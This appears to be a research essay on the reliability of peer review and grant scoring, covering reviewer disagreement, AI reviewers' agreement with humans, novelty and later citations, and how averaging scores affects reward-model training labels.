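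The true subjective share is probably higher than 50%. If half of the variation in individual scores were shared, averages of three reviews should correlate at 0.75 between committees, according to the Spearman–Brown formula. They correlated at 0.55, which implies that about 29% of the variation in individual scores was shared. A simulation by Cortes and Lawrence also suggests a higher subjective share. It assumed 50% subjectivity and predicted that a second committee would accept just over 60% of the first committee's papers. The real figure was about 50%, although they consider the difference within the margin of error.

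Discussion is a likely cause, because reviewers on the same committee read each other's reviews and adjust their scores. Fitting a model to the adjusted scores then attributes the resulting agreement to the paper itself. Huang describes this problem in data from another conference. Huang also calculates, from the correlation between the 2021 committees, that a single review has a reliability of 0.26 if each paper had four reviewers, or 0.32 if each had three. So the NeurIPS experiments, the journal studies and the broader grant studies all put the reliability of one review at roughly 0.3.

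Cortes and Lawrence compared the 2014 submissions' review scores with how often each paper had been cited seven years later. For the 414 accepted papers, the correlation between review score and citations (on a logarithmic scale) was 0.05, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. For the 680 rejected papers they could trace, it was 0.22. They conclude that reviewers were good at identifying poor papers and bad at identifying good ones.

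Part of this contrast may be due to range restriction, which also lowered agreement in the NIH mock panels, because accepted papers all have fairly high scores. Even so, an accepted paper's score had almost no relationship to its later influence. Two other ratings predicted citations slightly better among accepted papers. Reviewers' ratings of potential impact correlated with citations at 0.16, and their confidence in their own reviews correlated at 0.25, possibly because clearly written papers both make reviewers confident and attract citations. One rejected paper received more citations than all but two of the accepted ones.

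Cortes and Lawrence don't think consistency should be a conference's main goal. Committees that accepted the papers with the most references would agree perfectly but choose badly. Since some errors are inevitable, Cortes and Lawrence would rather the errors vary, so that the same type of paper isn't rejected every time. An author whose unusual paper gets three unsympathetic reviewers can submit it elsewhere and may have better luck. A single reward model removes this protection, because it makes the same error each time the policy proposes an idea of a type it misjudges.

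### Human reviewers since 2025

Most of the recent data come from the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), another large AI conference, which also publishes the reviews of rejected papers. Huang used ICLR scores and decisions for 36,113 papers from 2017 to 2025 to simulate what a second committee would have decided. The estimated disagreement was between 20% and 25% in most years and 24.2% in 2025, with no clear trend. These are probably underestimates, because when tested on the 2021 NeurIPS experiment, the method gave 21.9% with four reviewers per paper, compared with the real 26.6%.

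Agreement looks much lower before reviewers have seen each other's scores. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (Guo, 2026) analysed the initial scores of 36,464 submissions to ICLR 2027, whose decisions are due in December 2026. One reviewer's score had a rank correlation of 0.20 with the average of the other two, which implies a correlation of only about 0.15 between two individual reviewers.

By contrast, *Tech Overview*, by Jiang and Ng, found a rank correlation of 0.41 between two reviewers for ICLR 2025. The 2025 and 2027 figures aren't directly comparable, because the public 2025 scores are final scores from after the discussion, and ICLR 2027 uses a coarser, four-point scale. Still, initial agreement may also have fallen. Huang cites a study by Kargaran and colleagues in which disagreement at ICLR shrank by only 9–10% after authors replied to their reviewers, so discussion may not explain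 the whole gap.

For training on comparisons, the most relevant figure is how often reviewers agree on which of two papers is better. *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured this in a broader sample of 26,731 submissions to 46 conferences. Reviewers agreed 61.0% of the time, so a different reviewer would reverse almost four in ten comparisons. If scores follow a bell curve, this agreement rate corresponds to a correlation of 0.34, the same as the journal average.

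### AI reviewers

AI systems now agree with human reviewers about as well as human reviewers agree with each other, and sometimes better.

| Scores | Papers | Human reviewer | AI reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2025, final (Jiang and Ng) | 147 | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| ICLR 2027, initial, Claude Opus 5.5 (Guo) | 99 | 0.23 | 0.44 |
| ICLR 2027, initial, GPT-6.1 Sol (Guo) | 119 | 0.14 | 0.31 |

The first row gives the correlation with one other human reviewer, and the other two rows give the correlation with the average of two reviewers. Guo's samples are small, and the margins of error for the AI models' lead just include zero. A lead wouldn't be surprising for a model that predicts the average opinion well.

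Some measures of agreement make AI models look like better reviewers than they are. *Style over Substance?*, a 2026 study of 504 ICLR papers, measures how close a reviewer's score is to the average of the others. On this measure, where 1 is a perfect match, a human reviewer gets 0.835 and three AI models get 0.791 to 0.882. A reviewer can do well on it by giving every paper a middling score. The models in Guo's study came close to doing this, choosing one of the two middle points of the four-point scale in 473 of 475 reviews.

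Reviewers with equal accuracy can also make opposite errors. The automated reviewer in *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) has a balanced accuracy of 0.66 on ICLR 2025 papers, the same as human committees in the 2021 NeurIPS experiment. Balanced accuracy is the average of the success rates on accepted and rejected papers. But the automated reviewer accepted 52% of the papers that the conference had rejected, while human committees accepted 17% of the papers that the other committee had rejected. Human committees rejected more of the accepted papers, 52% compared with 17% for the automated reviewer.

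The models' verdicts also depend heavily on the version. Guo gave the same 183 randomly chosen submissions to Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 5.5, and the newer model's acceptance rate was 52 percentage points lower. On a separate set of 57 papers, their rankings correlated at 0.73, so the two versions ranked papers similarly but applied very different thresholds for acceptance. Guo also tested papers that had won awards at major conferences. Four leading models all reviewed 12 of these without recognising them, and all four recommended rejecting six of the 12.

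AI reviewers agree much more with each other than with people. Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, had AI models review 60 papers from ICLR 2026. The models' scores correlated at 0.49 with each other but at only 0.15 with human reviewers' scores. Baumann and colleagues see this agreement among models as a loss of diversity, because a second AI review that repeats the first adds little information. *APRES* (2026), which describes a system for revising papers, reports that many pairs of AI committees disagreed less often than the NeurIPS committees did, especially when the models came from the same company.

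Reviewers at AAAI, another AI conference, noticed that AI and human reviews missed different things. The conference gave all 22,977 papers in its 2026 main track an AI review without a score (Biswas, Schoepp et al., 2026, *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*). Of the reviewers and chairs who answered a survey, 47% said the AI review raised concerns a person would have struggled to find, and 49% said it overlooked points a person would probably have caught. Only 14% said it changed their evaluation of the paper.

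## What reviewer disagreement consists of

If one review has a reliability of about 0.3, about 70% of the variation in scores comes from something other than differences between the works. Averaging is useful for removing the part caused by moods and careless reading, but it shouldn't remove the part that comes from a researcher's well-founded doubts about a method.

### Level, pattern and occasion noise

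The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein use "noise" to mean unwanted variation in judgments of the same case. *Noise*, Sibony and Sunstein's summary of the 2021 book the three wrote together, mentions a study of criminal judges in which the average sentence was seven years and two randomly chosen judges differed by 3.5 years. The summary traces such differences to three sources.

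Level noise comes from differences in general severity. A harsh reviewer might score every proposal a point lower than colleagues do.

Pattern noise comes from reviewers responding differently to particular kinds of case. For example, one reviewer may be hard on proposals that rely on surveys and generous to laboratory work, while another does the opposite, even though their average scores are the same.

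Occasion noise is variation in one person's judgments. A reviewer might give the same proposal a 5 on a quiet morning and a 3 at the end of a long day.

Sibony and Sunstein consider pattern noise the largest of these in many settings, and say it reflects people's "values, preferences, and tastes". They still call it noise, because a prison sentence shouldn't depend on which judge hears the case. It is less obvious that a research score shouldn't depend on the reviewer. Two reviewers who have thought carefully about a proposal may still differ in their values, for instance if one cares most about a usable treatment and the other about understanding the disease. Or they may want the same thing but disagree about what will work.

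Only the reviewer's reasons distinguish a considered difference like this from pattern noise, because the two look the same in the scores. A reviewer with a considered view about a certain kind of proposal consistently scores it differently from colleagues, and so does a reviewer with an unexamined prejudice against surveys.

### Asking the same reviewer twice

A score combines the reviewers' shared opinion of a proposal, the reviewer's general harshness, the reviewer's own stable opinion of the proposal, and the effect of the occasion. Suppose a proposal that averages 5 out of 7 gets a 2 from someone who usually scores a point below colleagues. Harshness accounts for one of the three missing points, and we know this only because the reviewer also scored other proposals. The other two points could come from a lasting objection, a bad afternoon, or both. Recruiting more reviewers doesn't separate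 these causes, because each new reviewer also gives a single score that mixes them.

A second score from the same reviewer would help separate stable differences between reviewers from variation between occasions. If two different reviewers' scores correlate at 0.3, and one reviewer's scores on two occasions correlate at 0.8, then 30% of the variance is shared opinion, 20% changes with the occasion, and 50% is harshness and stable personal opinion. If the same-reviewer correlation were only 0.4, the stable personal part would be 10% and the occasion would account for 60%. Agreement between reviewers is equally low in both cases, but in the second case a model would have little individual taste to learn.

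*An experimental study of simulated grant peer review* points out that researchers have mostly studied agreement between grant reviewers, not reviewers' consistency over time. Evidence from related tasks suggests that people agree with themselves much more than with others. *Reproducibility of radiomics quality score* tests a checklist for rating studies in radiomics, a field that extracts measurements from medical images. Three raters used the checklist twice, and the ICCs between their first and second total scores were 0.52, 0.91 and 0.99. For individual checklist items, the average kappa was 0.70 to 0.88 within a rater, but only 0.18 and 0.43 between the raters in two groups. In *From Citations to Contributions* (2026), annotators scored the sections of 50 research papers and later scored them again. For 42 of the papers, the two rankings of the sections correlated at 0.8 or more.

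These figures probably overstate the stability of judgments about research ideas. Raters have less room to change their minds when filling in a checklist than when judging whether a project is worth funding, and those who remember their first answers can repeat them.

Consistency also doesn't guarantee a good judgment. The language model Claude Sonnet 4.6 repeated its section scores even more closely than the annotators did, but *From Citations to Contributions* warns that a model can reproduce the same bias every time. Consistency tests also miss differences in interpretation, as Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Position*. People who rate AI outputs sometimes answer without having an opinion, or form one on the spot from whatever catches their attention, and repeating the question can expose both. But if one rater always takes "helpful" to mean informative and another always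 takes it to mean emotionally supportive, both will pass the test while answering different questions. Reviewers could also differ consistently in what they take "novel" to mean.

Averaging doesn't necessarily remove the effect of inconsistent raters. When Ghafouri and colleagues dropped the most inconsistent raters from data on harmful content, the majority verdict changed for 18.6% of prompts and the mean rating moved by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. Random errors would largely have cancelled out, so these raters must have leaned in one direction. They may also have held different views from the other raters, and if so, dropping them removed a viewpoint along with the noise.

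### 134,991 Norwegian reviews

For their 2026 study of the causes of disagreement, Hesselberg and colleagues collected 134,991 reviews of 28,573 applications to four Norwegian funders. They analysed 89,284 of them and excluded the rest, mainly because many had no second review of the same type to compare with. Reviewers scored applications from 1 to 7. The study measured disagreement as the distance between a reviewer's score and the average score that reviewers of the same type gave the application, so scores of 4, 5 and 6 give disagreements of 1, 0 and 1. The mean disagreement was 0.57 points.

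| Funder | Mean disagreement | Standard deviation of scores | ICC, one review | Reliability of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norwegian Cancer Society | 0.66 | 1.11 | 0.29 | 0.65 |
| Kavli Trust | 1.00 | 1.64 | 0.26 | 0.61 |
| Research Council of Norway | 0.56 | 1.08 | 0.23 | 0.50 |
| Foundation Dam | 0.54 | 0.84 | 0.18 | 0.50 |

Foundation Dam's reviewers differed the least in their scores for the same application but had the lowest ICC, another effect of range restriction. The Kavli Trust's reviewers differed by almost twice as much, but their scores also varied much more between applications.

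Before the analysis, Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2025), in *Registered report protocol*, predicted that hand-picked subject experts would agree more than panel members, who often review outside their field. Instead, expert review was associated with about 15% more disagreement. The experts also reviewed in depth, which was associated with 6% less disagreement, so on net they disagreed about 10% more than ordinary panel members. Hesselberg and colleagues suggest that experts notice more issues on which informed people can reasonably differ. If so, thorough reading removes some disagreement caused by carelessness, while expertise adds some that comes from careful judgment. But the experts may have disagreed more because they received the most complex applications, and the whole effect is less than a tenth of a point. Similarity in age and gender mattered even less.

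Hesselberg and colleagues also split the variance in disagreement by source. Stable differences between reviewers accounted for 3.1% and differences between applications for 24.1%. Another 55.2% was residual, meaning it was not attributed to any source in the model. Differences between funders accounted for most of the rest, and nearly all of that came from the Kavli Trust, which had only twelve reviewers.

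The 3.1% is a share of the variance in disagreement, not in scores, so it doesn't show that reviewers have no stable tastes. Suppose one reviewer gives every theoretical proposal a 6 and every experimental one a 4, and a colleague does the opposite. Every proposal gets a 6 and a 4, so both reviewers are always one point from the average. Their disagreement never varies, and the reviewers' share of its variance is zero, even though their tastes are the only reason they disagree. The share would also be zero if one gave everything a 4 and the other gave everything a 6. The 3.1% only means that few reviewers are habitually further from their colleagues than other reviewers are.

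Another calculation in the study gives better evidence about harshness. Adjusting every score for the reviewer's usual scoring level reduced disagreement by only about 1.5%, so differences in harshness were small at these funders. They were larger at NeurIPS in 2014, where Cortes and Lawrence estimated that they made up about 16% of the variance among reviewers of the same paper, but this was still a minor part. The adjustment doesn't remove disagreement caused by differences in taste. The two reviewers who differ over theory and experiment have the same average score, so they would disagree just as much after it.

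The 24.1% is weak evidence that some applications are more contested than others. When an application has two reviews, both scores are the same distance from their average, so all the variance in disagreement lies between applications. If scores vary randomly along a bell curve, that share is about 22% with three reviews per application and about 10% with four. The applications had 3.6 reviews on average, so much of the 24.1% could arise even if all applications were equally contested.

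Hesselberg and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement to ambiguity in the applications and to reviewers' individual readings of the criteria. They acknowledge that their measure can't separate justified from unjustified disagreement.

### Different readings of the same criteria

In *Peer Review of Grant Applications*, Abdoul, Perrey and colleagues (2012) interviewed reviewers for a French hospital research programme about how they assessed applications. Of 34 reviewers, 12 considered originality the most important criterion, 10 chose methodology and 4 chose feasibility, while some weighted all criteria equally.

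These preferences can produce large differences in score. Suppose two reviewers agree that a proposal deserves a 7 for originality and a 3 for methodology. The one who counts originality double gives it 5.7 overall, and the one who counts methodology double gives it 4.3. In *Commensuration Bias in Peer Review*, the philosopher Carole Lee (2015) argues that combining separate strengths and weaknesses into one number can itself bias what gets funded and published when reviewers systematically prioritize some criteria over others.

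Reviewers also disagree about each criterion, so different weights can't be the whole explanation. Lee, in *A Kuhnian Critique of Psychometric Research on Peer Review* (2012), cites single-review reliabilities of 0.17 for originality and 0.15 for methodology at the Australian Research Council, and 0.12 to 0.28 for several criteria at two psychology journals. Lee thinks reviewers often agree that novelty matters but disagree about what is novel. In medicine, novelty may mean a new therapy that beats the standard one, while behavioural scientists look for an effect that nobody has reported. Researchers in the same discipline can also differ in this way.

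Written reviews fit this explanation. Lee cites a 1990 study by Donald Fiske and Louis Fogg of more than 400 reviews of 153 psychology manuscripts. Two reviewers of the same manuscript rarely made the same criticism, but they also rarely contradicted each other, because they wrote about different aspects of the work.

Careless reviewing could also produce this evidence, because reviewers who skim would agree poorly on originality and catch different flaws. The recorded conversations between AI safety researchers contained both misreadings and real differences of opinion. Lee accepts that nobody has measured how much of the disagreement in peer review is reasonable.

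### Why a field might want its members to disagree

Studies of reviewer reliability use standards from psychological testing. Lee lists typical reliabilities of over 0.9 for intelligence tests, about 0.6 for essay marking and about 0.2 for the Rorschach inkblot test. The reliability of a single peer review is much closer to that of the Rorschach test than to that of essay marking. This comparison assumes that a proposal has a single level of quality, which reviewers measure as a test measures intelligence. Lee rejects this assumption, partly because editors have good reason to choose reviewers with different expertise, as Bailar also argued.

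Lee's argument builds on the work of Thomas Kuhn, a historian and philosopher of science who thought that some disagreement helps science. Kuhn's first premise is that scientists share standards, which he lists in *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice* as accuracy, consistency, broad scope, simplicity and fruitfulness.

He then argues that shared standards don't settle the choice between theories, because the standards are imprecise and conflict with one another. Copernicus's theory that the earth moves round the sun needed fewer circles than Ptolemy's to explain the general pattern of planetary motion, but calculating a planet's position took about as much work with either. Copernicus's theory also contradicted the accepted physics, which required a stationary earth. An astronomer could apply all five standards competently and choose either theory.

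The argument also requires that the worth of some theories becomes clear only after people have worked on them. Copernicus's system was no more accurate than Ptolemy's until Kepler revised it, more than sixty years after Copernicus died. Kuhn points out that nobody would have made those improvements without finding other reasons to prefer Copernicus's system.

In the 1970 postscript to *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, Kuhn suggested that differences in how individual scientists apply shared values may be a scientific community's way of spreading its risks. If all scientists weighed those values identically, they would all work on whichever theory looked best at the time, and nobody would develop the others.

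The weakest part of the argument is the evidence that the spread helps. Kepler is a famous success, but the argument leaves out the researchers who spent careers on theories that failed. A lottery would also spread a field's efforts, and disagreement does this better only if dissenters' reasons have some connection to what eventually works. Lee considers disagreement between rival camps reasonable during a scientific revolution but leaves the question open for ordinary periods.

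Kuhn's argument also depends on scientists acting on their own judgment. If each of the five reviewers who scored ideas A, B and D could fund one project, all three ideas would be funded, whereas a funder who averaged their scores would fund only A. A panel with varied views therefore doesn't spread a field's risk across different ideas if the funder acts on the panel's average score.

### The applicant's objection

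Even if disagreement benefits the field, an applicant can reasonably object to losing a grant because of who happened to review the proposal. Hesselberg and colleagues argue that a review process lacks legitimacy if a plausible change of reviewers would reverse its decisions, whether the cause is noise or a legitimate variety of views. They compare such a process to a thermometer whose readings differ by 3 °C, which nobody should trust even if there is a good reason for the difference.

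Lee denies that a proposal has one true quality in the way that a patient has one true temperature. But the objection doesn't depend on that comparison, because two applicants with equally strong proposals can get opposite results depending on which reviewers they are assigned, and neither can influence the assignment. Lee concedes this, and notes that in the 1981 study of NSF proposals, a new set of reviewers would have reversed about a quarter of the decisions.

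One possible answer is that only the final decision needs to be consistent. Editors could choose reviewers who disagree and still reach the same verdicts as other editors would. In 2012, Lee found almost no research on whether they do. The NeurIPS experiments have since compared whole committees, including the chairs who weigh the reviews, and about half of the papers accepted by one committee were rejected by the other.

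Lee also discusses giving authors more chances to publish. Psychology and philosophy have many prestigious journals. Astronomy has few, but they accept 75–90% of submissions, which limits the harm from an unlucky assignment of reviewers. Grant applicants often have fewer places to apply.

Hesselberg and colleagues propose reducing the role of luck through clearer criteria, calibration and more independent reviews. Clearer criteria would make decisions fairer to applicants but would remove some of the variety Kuhn valued. If a funder fixes how much originality counts, reviewers can no longer act on their considered views about its importance.

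The fairness objection is weaker for a reward model, because the ideas it scores come from a policy rather than from applicants. However, Sibony and Sunstein warn that an algorithm trained on biased data can remove noise but add bias.

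## Whether contested ideas turn out better than agreed ones

Suppose two proposals have the same average score, but reviewers agree about one and are split over the other. If the contested proposal were more likely to lead to something important, a funder or reward model that used only the average would discard useful information. The usual argument for this is that novel ideas divide reviewers more than familiar ones do, and that ideas that divide reviewers produce unusually good results more often. The first claim has good support outside research but little within it. The second is hard to test, because the most relevant proposals rarely get funded.

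### Novelty and disagreement

The best-known evidence for the first premise comes from five studies in Johnson and Proudfoot's *Greater variability in judgements of the value of novel ideas* (2024). According to the University of Utah's *The fate of novel ideas*, participants in one study rated 1,088 business pitches from the television show *Shark Tank* for novelty. A second group judged the value of the 250 most novel and the 250 least novel pitches, and disagreed more about the novel ones. Another study found the same pattern in evaluations of films at the Sundance festival, even though the evaluators were industry insiders, connoisseurs and trained critics.

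According to Johnson and Proudfoot, people disagree more about new ideas because they have fewer shared reference points for them and so rely more on their own knowledge and preferences. They also found that observers interpret disagreement as a sign of risk and become less willing to support the idea. A contested idea may therefore lose support both because critics' scores lower its average and because the decision-maker sees that opinions are mixed.

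None of the five studies is about research. The science magazine Nautilus lists the other materials as abstract art, unusual sandwiches and people's intent to invest in novel ideas. Grant reviewers share much more training and literature than people judging a sandwich, so they may have reference points even for a new idea.

To test the premise, Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, ran a grant competition at an American medical school for research on endocrine-related disease. Each of 142 researchers scored 15 randomly assigned proposals from 1 to 10, without knowing who had written them or what other reviewers thought. A librarian gave each of the 150 proposals standard medical keywords, and the team measured a proposal's novelty as the share of its keyword pairs that had never appeared together in the published literature.

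Reviewers did not disagree more about the novel proposals. The standard deviation of scores was no different for the most novel fifth than for the rest. In a statistical model that let the spread vary with novelty, the estimated spread was slightly narrower for novel proposals, but the difference was indistinguishable from zero. The margin of error allows for a spread at most a little over a tenth wider for the most novel proposals than for the least novel.

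Boudreau and colleagues found that the most novel proposals got lower scores. The expected score was 2.7 points lower for the most novel proposal than for the least novel, and most of the drop occurred in the most novel fifth. At low levels of novelty, scores rose with novelty.

The size of this penalty is uncertain. It comes from a model that adjusts for topic, the applicant's publication record and features of the text. Without these adjustments, the drop is only 0.25 points and could be due to chance. The analysis also covers only 689 of the 2,130 reviews. At about 14 reviews per proposal, that is roughly 50 proposals, which is few for a model with so many adjustments.

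Reviewers could agree perfectly and still penalize novelty, so the spread of their scores would not reveal the penalty. Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025), in *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?*, found that NIH renewed risky grants at markedly lower rates, especially in newer areas of research and for inexperienced investigators. This could be excessive caution, but risky projects should also fail more often, and a funder has less reason to renew a failed project.

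The pitch and medical studies may have different results because they measure novelty differently. A proposal can combine keywords that nobody has combined before without seeming strange to a reviewer, while the *Shark Tank* participants rated how novel each pitch seemed to them. Johnson and Proudfoot also compared the two extremes of a very varied set, and proposals for one disease may not vary as much.

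Disagreement also has causes unrelated to novelty. In the medical competition, reviewers gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own work. The closest reviewers scored proposals about one point lower than the most distant ones did. A panel that mixes specialists and outsiders will therefore tend to disagree even about a routine proposal. Promotional language may also contribute. *Examining the Cognitive Gap Between Authors and Peer Reviewers* (2026) reports that, among moderately novel papers, reviewers disagreed more about novelty when the paper used more promotional language. The relationship was weak for papers at either end of the novelty scale. A large spread may therefore reflect an original idea, a mixed panel or promotional writing.

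### Why a funder might want disagreement

Linton (2016), in *Improving the Peer review process*, draws on the Black–Scholes model, a formula for pricing options, to argue for sometimes funding the proposals that panel members disagree about most, even when others have higher averages. An option gives its holder the right, but not the obligation, to buy something later at a fixed price. It is worth more when the future price is more uncertain, because the holder gains if the price rises a lot and doesn't have to buy if it falls.

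This might apply to two research projects that would each cost 5 units to complete. Reviewers agree that the first will be worth 5. Half of them think the second will be worth 9 and half think it will be worth 1, and either half is equally likely to be right. A funder who pays for both projects in full can expect to break even on each. But if a cheap pilot study could first reveal a project's true value, the funder would complete the second project only if it was worth 9. That gives a gain of 4 half the time, or 2 on average, minus the cost of the pilot. A pilot of the first project gains nothing, because its value is already known.

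This reasoning depends on disagreement between reviewers being a measure of uncertainty about the outcome, but a project can have one without the other. Every reviewer might see that a project has a one in ten chance of a breakthrough and score it 5, so there is no disagreement even though the outcome is uncertain. Or reviewers might all expect the same result from a safe project but disagree about whether the result matters, so their scores are far apart and a pilot wouldn't settle the disagreement. The argument also depends on funders being willing to stop projects early.

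Some scientists seem to value disagreement among reviewers. In *Choose Your Moments* (Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader, 2023), 313 biomedical researchers with NIH grants ranked projects for funding. Each project had a real title and abstract and 30 invented review scores, along with their average and a measure of spread. On a scale where 9 is the best score, the researchers would accept an average 0.1 points lower in return for a variance 1 point higher. This preference is mild. Raising the average by one standard deviation made a project 18 percentage points more likely to be chosen, while raising the variance by one standard deviation added 1.8 points.

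Even a mild preference for contested ideas can change which project wins. The five reviewers of ideas A, B and D in the first section used a seven-point scale. Rescaled to nine points, their average scores are 6.3 for A, 5.8 for B and 5.5 for D. Adding 0.1 for each point of variance raises B to about 6.7 and D to about 6.6, which puts both above A, whose score stays at 6.3 because its reviewers all agreed.

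That calculation probably extends the finding too far, because the scores for B and D fall into two separate clusters. Carson and colleagues found no extra preference for projects whose scores were split this way, although such projects were rare in their experiment. The researchers in it preferred a moderate spread. This preference was stronger among those whose own grants were closer to the project's topic, and it nearly disappeared among those whose work was furthest from it. In a separate experiment with 250 other scientists, a budget cut made participants more likely to drop the high-variance projects they had originally chosen.

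These results seem to conflict with Johnson and Proudfoot's finding that people hold disagreement against an idea. Scientists may be more used to mixed reviews than the general public, or disagreement may be easier to tolerate as a number in a table than as colleagues' objections. Either way, the experiment measures scientists' beliefs about contested projects, which could be wrong. Carson and colleagues chose this method partly because NIH would not give researchers the individual scores needed to compare disagreement with how the projects turned out.

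### Funded applications and their citations

Barnett, Glisson and Gallo (2018), in *Do funding applications where peer reviewers disagree have higher citations?*, made that comparison at a smaller organisation, the American Institute of Biological Sciences, which reviewed 2,063 biomedical applications between 1999 and 2006. Of these, 227 received funding. The typical application had ten reviewers, who scored it from 1 (best) to 5. The researchers counted citations to all the papers each project produced and adjusted the total for field and year of publication.

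Applications with better average scores later got more citations, and those with the very best averages got about twice the normal number. Disagreement among reviewers made no detectable difference to citations, whether measured by the standard deviation of the scores or by the gap between the highest and lowest.

If contested projects are gambles, their citations should also vary more, with more failures and more great successes. Barnett and colleagues looked for this and found no sign of it. The middle half of citation counts covered, if anything, a slightly narrower range for applications that reviewers disagreed about more.

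If the value of contested ideas lies in rare breakthroughs, a study of 227 projects could easily miss it. Suppose that one in 100 contested projects leads to a breakthrough, compared with one in 200 agreed ones. If half of the 227 projects were contested, we would expect about 1.1 breakthroughs among them and 0.6 among the rest. Reliably detecting this twofold difference would take about 4,700 projects in each group.

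### The selection problem

A larger study of funded projects would still have a second problem, which is that funders choose projects by their average scores. Suppose two applications each have ten reviewers, on the same scale where 1 is best. Nine reviewers give the first application 1.5 and a lone critic gives it 3.5, for an average of 1.7. Nine reviewers give the second 3.0 and a lone champion gives it 1.0, for an average of 2.8. Both sets of scores have the same standard deviation. With only one application in nine funded, the first would probably succeed and the second would almost certainly fail.

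Barnett and colleagues' data show this pattern. Among the funded applications, the standard deviation of an application's scores correlated at 0.80 with its worst score and only 0.05 with its best. So disagreement about a funded application usually meant that someone disliked an application most of the panel liked. Barnett and colleagues point out that applications with one enthusiast and many sceptics are missing from this group because their average scores were not competitive.

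Their study therefore answers a narrower question than the one in its title. It suggests that when most of a panel likes an application, a critic's low score doesn't predict a higher payoff. It can't show whether a supporter's high score predicts a higher payoff when most of the panel is unimpressed, which matters most for heterodox judgments in favour of an idea. Adjusting for the average score, as they did, doesn't solve this, because an unfunded project usually has no results to compare.

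Barnett and colleagues answer critics of such studies by arguing that if scores predict success, they should do so even among funded applications. This reasonably defends their finding about average scores, because those scores varied within the funded group. The argument is weaker for disagreement, because the funded group contained mostly one kind of disagreement.

### Papers that survive rejection

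Conference papers partly avoid the selection problem because authors can publish rejected papers elsewhere. Huang (2026), in *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research*, compared ICLR review scores with a measure of how much each paper redirected later research. The measure is based on the citation network, and a paper scores higher when the work that follows it differs more from the work it built on.

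The variance of a paper's review scores was almost uncorrelated (−0.005) with this measure of disruption. But the test covered only the 8,586 accepted papers with enough citation data, so the selection problem remains. Rejected papers with enough data were about as disruptive as accepted ones, with 10.3% in the top tenth compared with 9.5%. However, 71% of all rejected papers never reappeared, and those that did may have been the best.

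The measure may also be too crude to detect much. It ranked a well-known, award-winning paper on generating images below nearly three quarters of the other papers. Average review scores didn't predict the measure either, although they predict citations at least weakly in other studies. Since neither the average nor the variance predicted the measure, the result gives no reason to prefer one to the other.

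Huang also identifies 1,119 highly disruptive papers that had received low or sharply divided scores, most of which the conference had rejected. These are useful examples of what reviewers can miss, but Huang selected them for their later success. Many other papers with similar scores had little impact, so the examples don't show that a divided panel makes success more likely.

As with the Norwegian applications, some papers will look more contested than others by chance, because each has only a few reviews. This noise would hide all but a strong relationship between disagreement and success. The noise is less of a problem in Barnett and colleagues' study, where the typical application had ten reviewers.

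One recent result is slightly more favourable to disagreement. *Demanding peer review is associated with higher impact in published science* (2026) reports that among accepted papers, those that received stronger criticism were later cited more, and their reviewers also disagreed more with each other. But the extra citations could come from the revisions the critics demanded, or from selection, because an editor who publishes a paper despite harsh reviews has probably seen something good in it.

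### Projects funded despite low scores

The best way to learn about contested proposals with low averages is to fund some of them. ARPA-E, the US energy department's agency for high-risk technology, does this by letting programme directors overrule the reviewers. Goldstein and Kearney (2024), in *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds*, studied 1,216 proposals to the agency, most of which had two to four reviews. Directors tended to choose proposals that at least one reviewer rated highly, and a low score from another reviewer did little to deter them.

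Of 165 completed projects, 55% would not have been funded if the agency had simply chosen the proposals with the highest average review scores. Goldstein and Kearney found that, in the short term, these projects did as well on average as the rest in publications, patents and commercial progress such as private investment.

This is some of the most useful evidence available because it includes projects that most funders would have turned down, but it doesn't show that disagreement predicts success. A low average score can come from a split panel or from one that agreed the proposal was mediocre, and the comparison combines the two. The directors also knew the field, read the reviewers' comments and saw the applicants' replies. Their choices may have worked because they could tell which enthusiastic reviewers had good reasons and which were careless, which a rule based only on scores could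 not do. Most breakthroughs in energy technology would also take longer to appear than the few years the study covers.

### Citations as a majority measure

Most of these studies measure success by citations or by metrics derived from them, which aggregate the field's opinion. Each citing paper adds one to the total, whether its authors built their whole project on the cited work or mentioned it in passing, so a paper that 200 researchers find mildly useful scores higher than one that transforms the work of 20. An unorthodox judgment in favour of an idea therefore usually counts as correct only if much of the field comes to share it.

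Acceptance decisions also affect citation counts. *An Open Review of OpenReview* (2020) found a correlation of 0.46 between review scores and citation rates for ICLR 2020 submissions, mostly because high-scoring papers were accepted and then gained readers from appearing at the conference. *What Have We Learned from OpenReview?* (2021) disputes how much acceptance matters, since rejected papers with higher scores also tended to get more citations. To the extent that exposure matters, reviewers partly create the success they seem to predict, and a contested paper they reject gets fewer citations than it would have if accepted.

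The bias can also favor contested ideas, because critics have to cite a paper to attack it, which raises its citation count. But novel work often takes longer to gain recognition, and a study that counts citations too early will miss some of it. The same problems arise when developers use citations as training labels.

A fairer test would fund proposals at random from among those with similar average scores, including low ones, and follow both the contested and agreed proposals for many years. Carson and colleagues think the big agencies are unlikely, for political reasons, to run a large trial of different selection rules. But in 2023 they noted that the economists Chiara Franzoni and Paula Stephan were running a related experiment with the Novo Nordisk Foundation.

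Until such results exist, a developer has no good evidence for rewarding an idea simply because reviewers disagree about it. The evidence doesn't justify ignoring the disagreement either, because researchers have barely tested the case of a lone champion. An average and a standard deviation would not be enough to study that case. In the example of the two applications, the critic and the champion produce the same standard deviation, and only the individual scores distinguish them.

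## Averaging disagreement into one label

Developers usually merge reviewers' judgments before or while training a reward model. They can average the scores, take a majority vote, or pool everyone's comparisons without recording who made them. All of these methods favour the majority view, but they differ in how much influence they give the minority.

### Merging the same five reviews in four ways

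In the running example, all five reviewers give idea A a 5. B gets 7, 7, 3, 3 and 3, and D gets 2, 3, 3, 7 and 7.

The mean scores are 5.0, 4.6 and 4.4. Training on all fifteen scores separately gives the same result as training on these means if the model returns one number per idea and training minimises squared error, because the mean has the smallest total squared error. The model would learn 4.6 for B, although no reviewer scored B within 1.5 points of 4.6.

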